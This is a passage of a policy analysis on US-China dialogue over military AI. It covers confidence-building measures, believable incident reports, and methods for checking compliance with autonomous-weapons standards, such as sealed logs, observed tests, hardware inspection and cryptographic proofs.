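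Former American officials make a more self-interested case for the talks. They argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. Similar fears of espionage helped end the nuclear laboratories' cooperation in the 1990s.

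### What confidence-building measures would reveal

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as giving notice or exchanging information, that lowers the risk of misreading another state. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September agreement is a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. The agreement does not limit what either country may build, and it has no means of enforcement or verification.

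*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, gives the most detailed list of such measures for military AI. Marijan and Argüello propose others. The table ranks the main measures roughly from least to most revealing.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of human control over nuclear launch | A policy, but nothing about the equipment | Rules out fully automatic launch, if both sides keep the promise |
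| Joint crisis exercises with invented systems | How officials might react under pressure | Contacts and procedures that already work when a crisis begins |
| Publishing how the military tests AI | Which checks it makes, but not the results | Reassurance, and a method to copy |
| Rules for encounters with autonomous vehicles | How the vehicles behave near others in peacetime | Fewer collisions and misread manoeuvres |
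| Marking autonomous vehicles | Which vehicles have no human in control | Less risk of taking a fault for an order |
| Notifying incidents | That a system failed, and perhaps why | Less risk of retaliation for an accident |
| Advance notice of tests or deployments | Where and when to send spy planes | Fewer surprises |
| Regular reports on systems, incidents and near misses | Types of system and patterns of failure | A better idea of what the other side is fielding |
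| Observers at exercises | Speed, tactics and visible weaknesses | Direct evidence of how people control the system |

The measures at the top are easy to accept because they require little of countries, but most of them would also change little. A promise about nuclear launch is an exception if it prevents even a small chance of catastrophe. Argüello makes a good case for starting with exercises and reviews of each other's national rules, since the nuclear field has used similar methods that don't necessarily disclose sensitive information. For example, an exercise about a fictional fault in a fictional drone could still reveal that nobody on one side knows whom to call.

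Publishing test methods looks quite useful for how little it gives away. If China adopted the American practice of keeping a set of test images away from developers, its engineers would get a more accurate error rate and might withdraw a model that they would otherwise have trusted. The practice would also help them improve the model, which would benefit China's military. But the Pentagon has already published the method, so sharing it now would give away little more. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that the two governments plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, which would be a natural place to start.

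Horowitz and Scharre's proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. The United States and China already have a 2014 memorandum on encounters between their ships and aircraft, to which they could add rules for uncrewed vessels. For example, an uncrewed boat might have to slow down within 500 metres of a crewed ship and keep its weapons pointed away. The other side could check compliance by watching the boat.

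Rivals could exploit such a rule, a problem that the 1972 agreement largely avoided. Because software follows a rule every time, a captain who knows that American boats always give way could push them out of an area. Negotiators could reduce the problem by prohibiting deliberate obstruction and letting a human operator override the rule. They would also need to agree that the rule lapses in war.

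Marking vehicles as uncrewed could help rivals avoid escalation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that the expected 150 deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Knowing that nobody was aboard may have prevented an escalation. But a rival might also be more willing to attack or seize a vehicle if it knows that nobody will be killed. A mark that distinguished autonomous vehicles from remotely controlled ones would also help an enemy decide which to deceive with decoys and which to jam.

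Marijan suggests that states should also be more open about decision speeds and the time pressure on operators. Some operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, though Israel has not disclosed its procedures. Such figures would help outsiders judge how much control humans have, but an enemy could use them to work out how many false targets would overwhelm the operators. Armies are therefore unlikely to publish exact numbers for current systems. They might accept a published minimum, such as a rule that nobody approves a target in less than two minutes.

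### Making an incident report believable

The incident channel is the measure that the United States and China are closest to adopting, but its obvious weakness is that either country could use it to lie. If an autonomous Chinese boat rammed an American destroyer and China reported a software fault, the report alone should not change American minds very much, because China would probably say the same if it had ordered the attack.

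China could make the report more believable by doing something that would put it at little disadvantage after a real fault but at a large one after a deliberate attack, such as withdrawing every boat with the same software for a week. Suppose American officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and estimate that China would withdraw the boats 90% of the time after an accident but only 20% after an attack. If China withdraws them, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. China would reveal that several boats share the software, but not what the fault was.

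The two governments could agree in advance on such steps and on a short report giving the time, the place and the measures taken to prevent a repeat. They would also have to decide which officials would handle calls. The 1972 agreement connected naval officers, who met every year and understood each other's ships. Bessent, a treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the September talks, and neither government appears to have named a military contact for the new channel. A named contact may not help if a government refuses to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

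## Checking whether other states keep to a standard

Even a believable incident report covers only one event. To check whether a country keeps to a standard in ordinary operations, its allies and rivals would need evidence from its weapons, software and records, which armed forces guard closely.

### Counting missiles and checking software

Limits on nuclear weapons were easier to check than standards for military AI. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, neither side could deploy more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. Missiles need silos, submarines or large launch vehicles, many of which satellites can photograph. The treaty also let inspectors visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads. Either country would have needed a long time to build another hundred missiles.

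An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the same aircraft can work both ways and that only the control software differs. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. The best evidence of whether a person or the software chose a target is in the operator's and the drone's logs, but armed forces keep these secret because the logs also show how they fight. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, and Altmann doubts that they will give them up soon.

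*AI Verification* (2021) quotes a useful test for verification proposed by Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defense secretary. A country must detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", but it can miss smaller ones. An update that changes a setting on 10,000 drones overnight is militarily significant, unlike a change to one drone, and the other side might get no warning.

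Vague norms also make checking harder. Even an inspector with every American record could not prove that a commander had failed to exercise "appropriate" judgment, because nobody has agreed on what the word requires. ICRAC (2018), a group of experts who campaign for robot arms control, proposed requiring a human to decide on each use of force, which is easier to check. Checking compliance with that rule would still reveal little about the use of a decision-support system like Maven, where a human already makes the final decision but may barely examine the target.

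### Five possible checks

| Check | What the state provides | What an inspector learns | How the state could cheat | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Policies and review procedures | What officials are supposed to do | Ignore or waive the rules in secret | Yes, but outsiders rarely see the results |
| Observed tests | A weapon and a test range | How one version behaved that day | Load special software for the test | For ordinary military exercises |
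| Sealed logs | Codes now, recordings later | Whether an operator approved an attack | Leave out attacks or stage approvals | Not as a complete system by 2024 |
| Hardware inspection | A drone, or its wreckage | What the drone could have done | Encrypt or destroy the evidence | Investigators already examine wreckage |
| Confidential proofs | A locked model and its test results | How that model performed | Use a different model in the field | In research, not between armed forces |

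The United States publishes more about its approval of autonomous weapons than most countries do, but outsiders can't tell whether any weapon has completed the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had needed it. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review for those that did. By 2023 the Pentagon no longer discussed individual reviews, and it would not tell DefenseScoop why. One Pentagon expert said the revised process had started but the details were classified.

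Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because naming a weapon could reveal that it exists. But the Pentagon could publish yearly totals of reviews, approvals, refusals and waivers without giving away much. The Senate based its draft rules on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), which would require an annual report, but only to the congressional defence committees. Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", so even a public total would not show how many versions of the software anyone had reviewed.

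**Observed tests.** Suppose a treaty required the munition from the earlier sections to deactivate itself after an hour, and foreign observers watched the timer work in 30 launches. They could conclude only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 10 launches, by the calculation in the section on testing. They also could not be sure the army would use the same software in war. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. An army could do this more easily, because it would know when the observers were coming. Observers could make cheating harder by choosing munitions at random from a stockpile, but the army could still update the software on the whole stockpile the next day.

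**Sealed logs.** In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their scheme would require a human to control every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and did, and who was in command. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each recording into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
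3. The control station sends its code to the drone immediately after the attack, as evidence that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the codes, while the army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the recordings are no longer useful to an enemy, the organisation requests some of them and checks them against the codes.

The organisation could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 drone attacks, 20 of them without human approval, and the organisation checks 100 at random. It would have an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If only two attacks lacked approval, the chance would fall to 19%. Random checks would probably catch a regular practice but miss a rare exception, which may be good enough for Nitze's test.

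This assumes that the army records its own violations. If it leaves them out, the organisation needs other evidence of an attack, such as wreckage or a bystander's video, before it can demand the missing record. The army could also have an operator approve every target without looking. A matching code proves that nobody altered the recording afterwards, but not that the operator examined the target. The recording would still show how many seconds the operator took.

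The scheme would not suit the munition in the example, which has no radio link and destroys itself when it attacks. The army could seal a record of the commander's launch settings, but not of each choice of target. For remotely operated drones, Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armies already record their attacks. It would be harder to persuade governments to take part and to find out how they might cheat.

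**Hardware inspection.** Wreckage can provide evidence that a government never agreed to share. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) considers a drone's inability to receive commands strong evidence of autonomy. But the drone might only have flown to coordinates entered before launch. He considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence against autonomy. Many drones could have both a receiver and such a chip, in which case inspecting the hardware would reveal little about whether the drone was autonomous. Behaviour may help, for example if hundreds of drones respond to a surprise faster than their operators could direct them.

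Investigators already trace the parts of captured drones, but a case from Libya shows how hard it is to prove that a drone was used autonomously. A 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers there. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. Public evidence has not settled the dispute.

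**Confidential proofs.** Cryptography could let an army prove how a model performs without handing the model over. The army would first publish a hash of the model, so that it could not substitute another one during the test. An inspector would then supply test images, and the army would return the model's answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that the hashed model produced them. The inspector might learn that the model mislabelled 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, without learning its weights. Researchers have produced such proofs for image-recognition models, but making one takes much more computing than running the model. The proof also can't show which model the army has installed in its drones.

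Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to check the very large AI systems that a country declares and to detect those that it hides. Their technical methods use security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They would combine these with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They conclude that these methods could eventually give states confidence in each other's compliance, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on such an attempt.

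Baker and colleagues cover only AI that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. Their methods might therefore help check the training of a large language model for military planning, but they probably wouldn't help with a small recognition model that runs on a drone. Whistleblower programmes could start soonest, but they suit a project with thousands of employees better than a drone unit where two technicians can change a setting.

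### What an incident report would contain

Incident reports could reveal failures that inspectors would never see. If the munition attacked a civilian bus, a useful report would contain the entries below, but the army would have a reason to withhold each one.

| Entry | Why others want it | Why the army might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and harm | To compare the report with other evidence | It could be evidence of an unlawful attack |
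| Weapon and software version | To find out who else has the same fault | It confirms that the weapon is in service |
| Weather, terrain and light | To avoid those conditions | It shows an enemy when the weapon fails |
| What operators knew, and how long they had | To distinguish human error from software error | It exposes officers to blame |
| Suspected cause, including enemy interference | To repair the fault | It may confirm that an enemy's trick worked |
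| Action taken afterwards | To judge whether the danger remains | It may reveal that weapons are out of service |

Civil aviation deals with many of the same conflicts. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can send representatives. The investigation aims to prevent another accident rather than assign blame, and a preliminary report is due within 30 days. American pilots and air traffic controllers can also report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty.

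These international rules exclude military aircraft, and airlines do not normally have to worry that an enemy will use a report to cause another crash. But armed forces can release more than they often do. After a serious accident, the US Air Force can hold a confidential safety investigation, so that crews speak freely, and a separate one that produces a public report. It could investigate AI incidents in the same way.

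No American federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents, according to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026). The House draft discussed in the section on system safety would encourage staff and contractors to report in good faith, but it would prevent adverse contract action only "on the basis of that report alone". An official who wanted to punish a contractor could therefore cite another reason. The repository in the Senate's draft would help the Pentagon learn from its failures, but an ally with the same drone might hear about a fault only if Washington chose to share it.

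### How officials handled a fictional incident

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explored these problems in exercises at five regional meetings in 2025. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes how participants responded when a fictional military AI system caused unintended harm, first while working as intended and then because of a malfunction.

Participants wanted clear procedures for suspending the system immediately and sending in specialists to reconstruct the decisions and look for faults or outside interference. They also wanted to examine the supplier's contract to determine who should pay for the damage. This matters especially to buyers in poorer countries, who could otherwise have no effective legal claim against a foreign supplier. Participants recommended informing neighbours and allies to restore trust, and reporting incidents internationally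 so that others could learn from them.

They did not settle who should lead a joint investigation. In aviation, the country where the accident happened leads, but this rule would be difficult to use in war because that country might be the enemy.

In another part of the exercise, participants voted on which safeguards they would want when buying military AI. Independent third-party review received relatively few votes, and almost none at the meeting for West Asia and the Middle East. European and North American participants were more open to it. Some participants feared that a reviewer would expose confidential information, and suggested vetting reviewers thoroughly or having another government body or parliament do the review. These votes cannot be used to predict how governments would behave after a real accident, but officials who hesitate to admit a reviewer during a fictional purchase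 would probably be at least as reluctant after a real attack had killed civilians.

### Is a norm worthless if nobody can check it?

A country that obeys a rule while its enemy secretly breaks it could lose a war. Altmann argues that fear of this can lead even honest governments to cheat. The argument is persuasive for rules that require giving up a real military advantage. If autonomous drones react several seconds faster than remotely piloted ones, a government that gives up the autonomous ones will want strong evidence that its enemy has too.

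Other rules are worth following whatever the enemy does. An army that tests its drones properly, for example, is less likely to kill its own soldiers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 illustrates both situations. It has no system of routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military need for them. The lack of inspections mattered much more for a government that wanted the weapons.

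Self-interest can lead states to follow rules against weapons that endanger their own users. It is less reliable when the likely victims are foreign civilians, or when a desperate army prefers a faulty weapon to none. It also fails when commanders do not know about a fault.

Allies can demand evidence that a rival would never receive, such as test results or access to logs. But these demands work only if the ally could realistically refuse the weapon or withdraw its cooperation. A small country that relies on American protection may accept an American drone without the test report it wanted.

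Reputation can influence governments that want others to trust them, if somebody can produce evidence of a violation. Kallenborn expects checks after the fact to discourage particularly egregious uses of autonomous weapons, but not all use. The UNIDIR meetings offer some evidence that norms can matter without inspections, as participants reported that governments had used the REAIM texts to inform national strategies and legal reviews of weapons. However, this evidence relies on governments' own accounts, and the study was funded by South Korea and Spain, which have both hosted REAIM summits.

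Reputation has less influence on a government that openly rejects the goal. Computer Weekly quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN forum that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Accusing Russia of neglecting human control is unlikely to embarrass it much. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* questions whether international agreements have any practical effect when the most powerful countries openly sideline them. Such agreements may still influence smaller countries that need allies and suppliers, but cannot assure those countries that a powerful enemy will observe the same limits.
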